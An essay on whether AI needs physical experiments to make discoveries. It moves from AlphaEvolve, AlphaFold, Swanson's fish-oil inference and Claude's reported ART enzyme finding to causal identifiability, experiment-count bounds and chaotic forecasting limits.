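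AlphaEvolve also improved some of Google's own software, including code used to train its Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues report that this code ran 23% faster on average and that the model's total training time fell by 1%. The score was a running time, which the computer could measure itself.

### Machine learning research

To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher runs an ablation, training one model with the method and another without it. This controlled experiment happens entirely inside a computer. The code and its inputs determine the result, apart from small irregularities in the hardware. But nobody knows how to work out the result without running the code, so researchers take the same precautions as other experimenters, such as using controls and repeating trials.

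Agents in this field need computing power to run experiments, much as chemists need a laboratory. If one experiment takes eight processors a full day, a cluster of 1,000 processors can run only 125 such experiments a day, however many ideas the agents have.

These experiments are easy to automate, but their results are harder to judge than a proof in Lean. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that make no difference, and chance shifts each score by a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 100 will look about 1.25 points better than it is. An agent that tests more ideas will find more of these false improvements, and only a fresh run of the winning change will show that they are false.

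*CodeScientist* (Jansen et al., 2025) combined ideas from research papers with ready-made pieces of code, and ran hundreds of experiments on language model agents and virtual environments. The system reported 19 discoveries. Reviewers then assessed them as they would conference papers, and Jansen and colleagues examined the code and tried to replicate the results. Six of the 19 turned out to be at least minimally sound and incrementally new.

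The models behind CodeScientist are now old, but newer ones have had similar trouble. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the agents' work on both questions. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

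Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the original authors may have judged the work against their own approach. Still, the agents could build and run the experiments, so a lack of instruments is an unlikely explanation for the rejections. A more plausible explanation is that the agents chose the wrong experiments or drew the wrong conclusions from them.

### Are these scientific discoveries?

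Someone who thinks discovery requires experiments might reply that none of this is science, because science investigates nature, while a theorem or a faster program belongs to mathematics or engineering.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is one of the two parts of a Clay Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions match measurements extremely well. A proof that its equations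 are consistent adds no evidence that particles obey them.

The Navier–Stokes result is similar. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a blow-up shows only that the equations stop being a complete description of the flow. To learn what the water does instead, someone would have to observe it.

But this only shows that the results are not discoveries about nature, and they could still be discoveries of another kind. Duerr and Mills, like most people, count Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a discovery, and a definition that excludes the Riemann proof because nobody did an experiment would exclude Wiles's too. Machine learning is even harder to exclude, because its researchers form hypotheses about things that exist, test them under controlled conditions and are often surprised by the outcome.

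Computers are physical objects, so running a program could be counted as a physical experiment. In that sense, every working AI system can already do physical experiments, and the claim that discovery requires them is no longer a reason to build robots.

Discovery therefore doesn't always need physical experiments. One sound counterexample is enough to show this, and the Riemann proof and the 48-multiplication scheme have both been checked very well. Both count as counterexamples however autonomous the AI was, because the people involved didn't need laboratories either. But they don't refute the narrower claim that discoveries about nature need new measurements, because theorems and matrix schemes would be just as true in a world with different physics.

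## Can data already collected yield new discoveries about nature?

An agent that works only with stored measurements can still learn something new about nature if the measurements contain a pattern nobody has noticed or support a conclusion nobody has drawn. Biologists, for example, have stored far more DNA sequences than they have had time to examine. It is harder to say how much to trust such a conclusion before someone takes a new measurement.

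### Darwin's materials

*Do It Like Darwin* points to two bodies of knowledge that existed before the theory of natural selection. Charles Lyell had argued that the earth was very old and that slow, ordinary processes had formed its mountains and caves. Breeders, by choosing which animals reproduced, had turned the descendants of wolves into breeds as different as chihuahuas and mastiffs. Darwin combined the two and reasoned that, over a long enough time, differences in survival and reproduction could change wild species much as breeders had changed dogs.

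The essay acknowledges that Darwin also needed the ideas of Thomas Malthus, who wrote about populations outgrowing their food supply. But it argues that Darwin had the theory by 1838, and that nobody had to run another experiment to think of it.

A commenter objected that Darwin had spent years on HMS *Beagle* collecting evidence that was new to science, including the variation among the Galápagos finches. The essayist replied that, as far as he knew, Darwin hadn't gathered geological evidence, but retracted this when reminded that Darwin was a geologist. He still held that the new observations weren't strictly necessary, even if Darwin personally relied on them.

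Some historical evidence supports that claim. In 1831 Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner and fruit grower, described natural selection in an appendix to a book about growing timber for warships. He had made no voyage like Darwin's, but he offered little evidence, and hardly anyone noticed the idea.

The commenter also objects that hindsight makes natural selection look more obvious than it was, and that another theory may have fitted the data of the time equally well. Lyell knew the geology as well as anyone and knew about domestic breeds, yet in 1832 he argued that species vary only within fixed limits. Breeders had produced very odd dogs, but the dogs all still belonged to one species. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had instead explained gradual adaptation by supposing that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. An AI trained on the literature of 1835 might have proposed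 natural selection alongside both of these views, with no strong reason to prefer it.

The old data also left a serious gap because they did not show how traits are inherited. Many naturalists believed that offspring were a blend of their parents. If every offspring were exactly the average of two randomly matched parents, the variance of a trait would halve each generation. After ten generations, about a thousandth of it would be left, and selection would have almost no variation to act on. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas eventually showed that the units of inheritance do not blend.

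Darwin's case is therefore good evidence that someone could form a major theory from existing data, but much weaker evidence that they could have known the theory was right. The commenter thought Newton and Einstein would be better examples, but the essayist replied that Einstein relied on thought experiments rather than data from another field.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a medical treatment without seeing a patient or entering a laboratory. His paper, "Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge", concerned a condition in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes overreact to cold. He reasoned as follows:

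1. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets (the cell fragments that help blood to clot) less likely to clump, and makes blood vessels less prone to constrict.
2. Other papers reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have more viscous blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that constrict too much.
3. The researchers in these two fields hardly cited each other, and Swanson found nobody who had connected their results.
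4. Since fish oil pushes each of these factors in the opposite direction from the disease, it might help people who have it.

Von Schacky and Weber's result is typical of the fish-oil literature. They tested two of the oil's fatty acids and concluded that one, docosahexaenoic acid, makes platelets less responsive. A rheumatologist looking for a treatment for cold fingers would have had little reason to read about it.

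Swanson's inference has the form "A changes B, and B accompanies C, so A may change C". This is a good way to find hypotheses, but it does little to establish them. For example, aspirin lowers fever, and fever accompanies pneumonia, but aspirin does not cure pneumonia. Swanson had several intermediate links, which made his suggestion more plausible, but any of them could have been a by-product of the disease.

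Such inferences are also too easy to generate. Ten thousand medical topics form about 50 million pairs, and a great many of these pairs will share some intermediate factor. Listing them all isn't enough for discovery, because a program still has to pick out the few that are worth a clinical trial, and trials take months.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They cooled the patients' hands and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

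The benefit was limited to patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own. Patients with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease, did not improve. Among the primary patients, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. They report a *p*-value of 0.05, but a two-sided exact test on those counts gives about 0.16, so the difference could well be due to chance.

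The researchers gave their own reason for expecting a benefit, which was that these fatty acids affect blood vessels when the blood supply is poor. The trial tested Swanson's hypothesis, whether or not his paper prompted it. It supplied a dose, an estimate of the effect and a distinction between two kinds of patient, none of which follows from the form of his inference. However, the trial had only 32 patients, and EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon*, a medical reference article, still describes the evidence for supplements such as fish oil as preliminary.

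### Borrowing a method from another field

Swanson connected two medical literatures. A language model is trained on papers from almost every field, so it might connect fields that are much further apart, but when researchers ask it for ideas, it tends to return the same few. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), a Stanford paper that *Do It Like Darwin* describes, proposes a two-step method to address this. The model first extracts the main features of a research problem and looks for problems with a similar structure in other fields. It then searches those fields for methods that might work on the original problem.

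In one case, the model had to predict how cells respond to a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to the cells. It compared cells to consumers, who react differently to the same economic policy, so the average reaction doesn't show how individuals react. It borrowed a method from economics, the finite mixture model, which treats a population as a mix of hidden groups that each respond differently.

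Suppose a treatment raises a gene's activity by 2 units in half of the cells and lowers it by 2 in the other half. A method that predicts no change for every cell gets the average right but every cell wrong. A mixture model with two groups can get both right.

The researchers measured the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of cells, where lower is better. The mixture model scored 0.42, the best result so far. Adding it to an existing method, Latent Additive, reduced the distance from 1.65 to 0.13. That method's prediction accuracy stayed about the same, as one would expect if the improvement was in describing the spread of responses.

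The paper also reports a more surprising analogy between chess and the design of oligonucleotides, short strands of DNA or RNA that can serve as drugs. The effect of a short motif depends on its position in the strand, just as the value of a chess piece depends on its square. The model borrowed a technique from chess programs, which keep a table of values for each piece on each square and shift gradually from an opening table to an endgame table.

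These are improvements in method, and the essay acknowledges that they are a smaller step than Darwin's. It is also unclear how much the analogy contributed, since biologists already use mixture models for other purposes and a good statistician might have suggested one without thinking of consumers. But researchers can check this kind of result much faster than Swanson's hypothesis, because they already have the cells' measured responses. They can withhold some of those responses from the model and compare its predictions with them.

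### The archive behind AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, shows how much an AI can learn from existing measurements when there are enough of them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is slow. In the most common method, they crystallise the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Some proteins take years to crystallise, and others never do.

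AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained the second version, which made the breakthrough in 2020, on the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of measured structures. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. Its custodians estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing the whole archive in 2020 would have cost roughly $17 billion.

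The program also relies on a much larger archive of protein sequences from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together across species are therefore probably close together in space. Jumper and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, found that accuracy drops substantially when the program has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

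New measurements were also needed to show that AlphaFold worked. In CASP, a competition held every two years, entrants predict the structures of proteins from their sequences alone. The organisers use structures that laboratories have recently determined but not yet released. Without these measurements, nobody could have been sure that AlphaFold had learned how proteins fold instead of memorising the archive.

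Biologists have since used AlphaFold's predictions to find enzymes they had missed. They usually look for new members of an enzyme family by searching for similar sequences, but two proteins can keep the same shape long after their sequences have diverged. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that Jennifer Doudna and colleagues found previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes, which belong to a bacterial defence system, by combining AlphaFold's structures with older search software.

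A program with no instruments solved most of a problem that had occupied biologists for half a century, but only after thousands of people had spent decades taking measurements. Few other fields have an archive as large, as consistent and as closely matched to the question. A commenter on *Do It Like Darwin* adds that a language model can do nothing if the data don't exist.

### An enzyme system in viral DNA

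In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system by searching stored DNA sequences. The system belongs to jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Its central component is a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene is next to a second gene, which encodes a protein of unknown function, and a row of evenly spaced repeats.

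The repeats attracted attention because they resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. In CRISPR, the DNA between the repeats encodes short RNAs that guide a cutting enzyme to its target. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why they gave this job to language models. The databases double every four years, and the usual software sorts sequences by features its programmers chose in advance. A human expert can notice something odd that nobody thought to specify, but no expert has time to look through billions of sequences.

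*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 215.6 million tokens over 949 sessions. They searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins and found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases. They then scored 3,564 families of candidate partner genes and submitted 19 reports for people to review.

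Anthropic's researchers gave the agents some guidance. According to Smartmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, they asked the agents to look for new reverse transcriptase systems and for undescribed partner genes next to the enzyme, but did not mention repeats. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that the researchers supplied five examples of reverse transcriptases and have not published the exact prompts.

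One agent sent another to inspect the DNA just before an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded the sequence as text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

People did all the laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The evidence for the different parts of the claim varies a good deal:

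| Claim about ART | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Repeats lie beside the enzyme and a partner gene | Stored DNA sequences |
| The phage makes a lot of RNA from the repeats | Published measurements, in which these RNAs reached 8% of a phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection |
| The array produces a set of separate short RNAs | New laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists, along with the published measurements |
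| The enzyme is active | None yet |
| The enzyme works on these RNAs | None yet |
| What the system does for the phage | Unknown |

The stored data were enough to find the pattern and to show that the phage uses that stretch of DNA, but not to show what the system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the function as unknown after an update on 28 October.

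ART's resemblance to CRISPR may not mean much. ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting enzymes, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that ART might be a new mechanism for editing genes. But Chip.pl's *Autonomiczne odkrycie w genomie gigantycznych fagów* (2026) cites Dmitri Perrin of Queensland University of Technology, who says there is no evidence that the two systems work alike. He points out that bacteria and phages have many related defence mechanisms, and that only CRISPR has proved flexible enough for precise programming.

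### Had someone already found it?

A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme, a reverse transcriptase in a giant phage called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that doesn't code for protein, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Anthropic acknowledged that others had identified the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports the company's claim that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the extra protein.

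Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. He told reporters for an article in The Irish Times that he came across the enzymes in 2022. He said that he and his colleagues, who call them "jumbotrons", had recognised the array and the protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They hadn't published these findings, but in 2023 a company he advised filed a patent covering the enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about the systems.

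Mestre also worries that Claude learned about the array from him. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude, and his team had told it about their unpublished analysis of the infection data that Anthropic's agents later used. He doubts that the agents could have found such a rare system so quickly on their own, but says he can't be sure, because "coincidences happen". Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

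Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats in the DNA itself, and they trace this ability to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is some evidence that the agent read the pattern instead of recalling it. The model's training may still have made it more likely to look there, and outsiders would need the prompts and full transcripts to examine that possibility.

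If Mestre is right about priority, Claude made at most an independent rediscovery, and if he is right about the source, the episode is little evidence of what an AI can find by itself. Either way, it still supports the claim that recorded data can yield discoveries. Mestre first identified the RNA genes with the help of the same published measurements, so a person, and perhaps also a program, found the array in a public archive.

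### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took an extreme position in "That Alien Message" (2008) on how little data a sufficiently intelligent system would need. He imagines a world of very clever people who receive a slow series of images from outside their universe. They work together on each image for years, and by the time the senders suspect anything, the recipients understand the senders' physics better than the senders expected.

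Yudkowsky argues that people use only a tiny part of the information that reaches their senses. He claims that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

His argument depends on counting information. On one common way of assigning probabilities, a theory that takes *k* more bits to write down than its rival starts out 2^*k* times less probable. Each bit of evidence in its favour doubles its odds, so a few hundred bits of evidence could make up for a few hundred bits of extra complexity. A single webcam image contains far more bits than that.

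But only evidence on which the theories disagree counts. The odds change according to

new odds = old odds × (probability of the frames under theory A) / (probability of the frames under theory B).

If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many pixels there are.

The pseudonymous physicist titotal examined the example in "Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple? An investigation" (2023) and concluded that it could not. Much simpler rules, such as a constant downward acceleration, explain the frames just as well, so the frames give no reason to favour general relativity.

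Some arithmetic supports titotal. Suppose the apple has fallen 0, 5 and 20 pixels in three successive frames. The distances between frames are 5 and 15 pixels, so it has sped up by 10 pixels per frame. Any three positions give some value for the acceleration, so the observer needs a fourth frame even to test whether it is constant. The observer also cannot convert the value into metres and seconds without knowing the scale of the picture and the time between frames.

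The difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions is also far too small to show up in an image. For an apple that falls one metre, the relativistic correction is of the order of *v*²/*c*², where *v* is the apple's final speed of about 4.4 metres per second and *c* is the speed of light. That is about 2 parts in 10^16, which changes the apple's position by less than the width of a proton. If a pixel covers two millimetres, this change is about one ten-trillionth of a pixel.

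Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he said only that the reasoner would consider general relativity, not that it would believe it. But this makes the apple almost irrelevant, because a mind that can run through the mathematically possible theories of gravity could list general relativity before seeing any frames.

Old astronomical observations can help decide between Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity, which centuries of webcam footage of falling apples could not do. In 1859, Urbain Le Verrier used such observations to show that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century on modern figures. The discrepancy remained unexplained until 1915, when Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it.

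## What can only a new measurement or intervention settle?

Existing measurements of Mercury's orbit could help decide between Newton's and Einstein's theories because the two theories predicted different orbits. When two theories predict the same result for every existing measurement, deciding between them requires a new one. A quantity or causal structure is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data would determine it. If it isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't settle it.

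### Which way does the cause run?

Suppose X is the level of a hormone in patients' blood and Y is the severity of a symptom, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The hormone may cause the symptom:

Y = 0.8X + *e*.

Or the symptom may raise the hormone:

X = 0.8Y + *u*.

Here *e* and *u* are random influences, each with mean 0 and variance 0.36. Each is independent of the cause in its equation, and all the variables follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

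In the first case, the variance of Y is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. The second case gives the same figures. The means, variances and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution of two variables, so both cases produce the same distribution of data. A hospital with a billion patient records could calculate the correlation to several decimal places and still not know whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

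An intervention can distinguish the two cases. If doctors use a drug to set X to 2, the first equation gives an expected Y of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. In the second case, the drug overrides the equation for X and does not affect Y, so the expected Y is still 0.

A third possibility is that a hidden factor H raises both. If X and Y each equal 0.894H plus independent noise with a variance of 0.2, their covariance is again 0.8.

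| What the doctors do | Hormone causes symptom | Symptom causes hormone | Hidden factor causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find patients whose X happens to be 2: average Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Set X to 2: average Y | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Set Y to 2: average X | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

Simulating the patients wouldn't help, because the simulator would reproduce whichever direction its programmer had assumed.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

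Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this kind of ambiguity is normal. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-layer hierarchy. The first layer covers which things occur together, the second what would happen if someone set a variable, and the third what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

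According to their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in a higher layer open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. For the first and second layers, the result holds for every model.

The proof of that step is simple when the variables are related. A hidden lottery could set all the variables at once, with each ticket listing a value for every variable and the tickets in the observed proportions. This model reproduces any observations exactly, but setting one variable in it doesn't affect any other. When the variables are unrelated, one can instead construct a model with an effect that doesn't show up in the observations.

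The difference between the layers can reverse a medical conclusion. In an invented example, Bareinboim and colleagues describe a drug whose users have a survival rate 43 percentage points higher than non-users. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug looks good in the records because doctors gave it to the patients most likely to benefit.

Experiments have limits too. Suppose half of the treated patients in a large randomised trial survive, and so do half of the untreated ones. The treatment may do nothing to anyone, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. Both possibilities give the same trial results, so the trial can't show whether a particular patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it, and a robotic laboratory couldn't either.

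The theorem shows only that data leave some causal questions open without further assumptions. It doesn't rule out learning about causes from observations, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. They spend much of their paper on assumptions that make causal conclusions possible.

### Inferring a cause without a new experiment

The hormone example is ambiguous partly because the noise is Gaussian. Suppose instead that X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, *e* is 0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability, and Y = 0.8X + *e*. The variances and the covariance are the same as before, but now there are only four possible outcomes:

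| X | Y | Y − 0.8X | X − 0.8Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.84 |
| −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.84 |
| −1 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.12 |

The third column is the noise if X causes Y. It is 0.6 or −0.6 equally often, whatever X is. The fourth column is the noise if Y causes X, and its size depends on Y. If the noise must be independent of the cause, only X causing Y fits the data. The LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) method uses this asymmetry to infer causes from observations.

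But the conclusion depends on the assumption that there is no hidden common cause. A lottery with four equally likely tickets, one for each row, would produce the same table without X affecting Y. The method uses this assumption in place of an experiment, and someone has to judge whether it is reasonable.

Sometimes events outside a researcher's control vary a cause almost as an experiment would. In the 1850s, two companies piped water to houses on the same London streets. One had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage and the other had not. During a cholera epidemic in 1854, the physician John Snow found 37 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of the first company and 315 among customers of the second. The comparison was strong evidence that dirty water spread the disease. Snow still needed new measurements, and he went door to door to find out which company supplied each house.

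An archive may also contain experiments. If a hospital's records include a trial in which doctors set the hormone level at random, a program that reads them years later has second-layer data, even though it never treated a patient. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that data from an experiment are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

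A language model can also use background knowledge. If the variables have names, it may have read that altitude affects temperature and not the other way round. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-4 identified the direction of a cause well above chance, and attributes this to the way scientific texts describe causes. Such knowledge helps least with the most valuable discoveries, because nobody has yet written down which way the cause runs.

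### How many experiments are necessary?

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012; first presented in 2005) shows how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among N variables. An experiment here is one arrangement in which researchers randomise some of the variables and observe the rest, and it may involve thousands of measurements. Observing all the variables without randomising any also counts as an experiment.

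Observation alone shows which variables are directly linked, and occasionally the direction of a link. For example, if V₁ and V₂ are unrelated to each other but both related to V₃, they must both be causes of V₃. In the worst case, every variable is directly linked to every other. Observation then reveals no directions, and each pair needs an experiment that randomises one of the two variables but not the other.

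If researchers can randomise only one variable at a time, they need N − 1 experiments for N variables when N is greater than 2. If they can randomise any number at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, with the logarithm rounded down if N isn't a power of 2. With eight variables, for example, they can number the variables in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for each pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and not the other. In a fourth experiment, the researchers only observe, which shows them which pairs have a direct link.

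For 1,000 variables, this reduces the number of experiments from 999 to 10. If the equipment can randomise at most ten variables at once, researchers need about 265.

Clever planning can therefore eliminate almost all of the experiments if the equipment allows it, but in the worst case some are still needed. The figures also depend on having no hidden common causes, feedback loops or sampling bias. There must be enough data to show exactly which variables are independent, and causal effects must not cancel each other out. Real systems often violate these assumptions, and researchers may then need more experiments.

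### One law, two ways of observing it

Sometimes researchers only need to measure something different. When a patient swallows a drug, the concentration in the blood depends on F, the fraction that the body absorbs, and V, the volume of fluid through which the drug spreads. In a standard model, these appear only as the ratio F/V, so a patient with F = 0.6 and V = 30 litres has the same concentration at every moment as one with F = 0.8 and V = 40 litres. Taking more blood samples after a swallowed dose can't distinguish these patients, but taking samples after an injection can, because the whole dose then enters the blood and F is 1.

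In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) built an agent that can recognise this situation. Language models propose laws and experiments, and an ordinary program changes each constant in the proposed law slightly and records how the predictions change. If some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same, the data can't determine those constants separately. The program then checks whether any experiment of the same kind could determine them separately. An agent that has stopped making progress can therefore learn whether to keep thinking, run a better experiment of the same kind, or try another kind.

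In the drug example, the program found that sampling the blood four times as often, or for three days instead of one, would not help. It recommended the injection, which pharmacologists also use. The program's main check is local, so it can miss a very different set of constants that fits the data equally well.

To test the agent, Shetty and Braga-Neto invented a universe in which two bodies attract each other roughly as in Newton's theory but also have hidden charges, which affect the motion only through their product. In one version, the agent saw only systems in which both charges were 1, so their effect looked like another constant in the law. Charges of 2 and 0.5 would have produced identical orbits. In the other version, the law was the same but the charges varied between systems, so their effect became visible.

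The agent inferred the hidden property and the simpler parts of the law in all eight runs with varied charges and in only one of eight with fixed charges. But the varied-charge runs differed in other ways too. Their prompt told the agent that each body had an unobserved property, which was most of what it had to discover. The agent also had extra fitting tools, and information carried over from one run to the next. In a follow-up experiment, varied charges without the extra tools were enough for the agent to find the hidden property in all eight runs, but it found the simpler correction to the law of gravity in only two.

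Shetty and Braga-Neto acknowledge that the comparison shows their switch works as designed but is not evidence of unprompted discovery. The mathematical part doesn't depend on the agent's performance. If the charges were fixed, nobody could have known they existed, and even varying them doesn't reveal the charge of each body.

It is unclear how often this problem arises in practice. Shetty and Braga-Neto ran their program on 62 equations from an existing benchmark, and the initial data were enough to determine the constants in 60 of them. One of the two exceptions describes an electrical circuit with three constants. The data can determine only two combinations of these constants, no matter how long the voltage is recorded. If an agent fails on one of the other 60 equations, the data are not the reason, at least when they are free of noise.

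They also examined *DiscoverPhysics*, a benchmark of simulated worlds. In two of its worlds, an explanation could get the top grade only if it named a particular mathematical operator instead of a power law, although the two produce exactly the same force and no permitted experiment can tell them apart. In these worlds, models whose predictions were accurate failed the explanation grade in all 15 cases, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without the problem. A benchmark can therefore make a model look worse at science by penalising it for not identifying something it had no way to find out.

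### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

Even if we know the laws exactly, we may need fresh measurements to predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. Let δ be the error in measuring the starting state, Δ the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, and λ the rate at which small errors grow. After a time *t*, the error is about δ*e*^(λ*t*). The forecast stops being useful at the time T when this error reaches Δ:

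δ*e*^(λT) = Δ, so T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Each tenfold improvement in the precision with which we measure the initial state divides δ by 10 and adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to T.

Chaotropy, one writer's analysis of films that IBM researchers had published, estimated these limits for a real double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Equations fitted to 16 of the films predicted the motion in five others for a median of 0.91 seconds before the error exceeded a tenth of the arms' total length. The writer then ran the equations from two starting points too close together for the camera to distinguish. The two simulated pendulums stayed within that same distance of each other for 1.40 seconds, which the essay treats as the limit for any forecaster using that camera. A camera ten times as precise would raise the limit to about 2.5 seconds, and one a hundred times as precise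 to about 3.5.

On these figures, errors double roughly every third of a second. A better theory of the pendulum could extend the forecast by at most half a second, from 0.91 to 1.40 seconds. The exact figures are uncertain because the camera may have run at 500 frames per second rather than 400, which would make every time a fifth shorter. The 1.40-second ceiling is also too high if the camera's errors are related from one frame to the next. A forecaster might beat the ceiling by using film from before the start to estimate the starting state more precisely, but a tenfold gain in precision would add only about a second.

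In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) made a similar calculation for a ball bouncing without friction between three round bumpers. The bumpers have a radius of 2 centimetres and are 5 centimetres apart, so any error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and the ball may then miss a bumper. Measuring its position ten times as precisely would add fewer than two bounces to the forecast.

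### Averages and control

Chaos makes individual paths unpredictable, but it may leave their statistics easy to predict. Take any number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Errors double at each step on average, so an initial error of one in a billion makes the forecast useless after about 30 steps. Yet for almost every starting number, the long-run average is 0.5 and a third of the values are below 0.25. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate both figures without measuring anything. Chaotropy grants that a long-run average can still be predicted after a forecast has failed. That average is enough to answer many scientific questions, such as how much pressure a gas exerts.

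A system may also be controllable even when it is unpredictable. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so it mostly stays away from the bumpers. The calculation about 12 bounces is therefore a poor guide to how many points a skilled player can score. Someone who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce at a time.

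This weakens the claim that chaos limits what an intelligent system can achieve, but it doesn't show that the system can manage without physical access. Control usually replaces one long forecast with many short ones, each starting from a new measurement. Chaotropy gives the example of a hunting dragonfly, which corrects its course 30 to 70 milliseconds after its prey changes direction and catches about 95% of its targets. A few chaotic or unstable systems can be controlled without sensors. For instance, shaking the pivot of an upside-down pendulum fast enough keeps it upright, but a person or machine still has to shake the pivot.

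### Why weather models need new observations

The atmosphere is chaotic too, so a forecast soon goes wrong unless it starts from recent measurements. Suppose, for simplicity, that errors double every two days. In a forecast for tomorrow, an error in today's measurements grows by a factor of about 1.4. If the most recent measurements are a week old, the forecast has to cover eight days and the error grows by a factor of 16.

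The European forecasting centre therefore compares each forecast with new measurements as they arrive, corrects its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and starts the next forecast from there. According to Chaotropy, the machine learning models that now match or beat the older ones were trained on decades of past weather, but they still start from the same fresh estimate. They can learn how the atmosphere changes from past data, but estimating its current state requires new observations.

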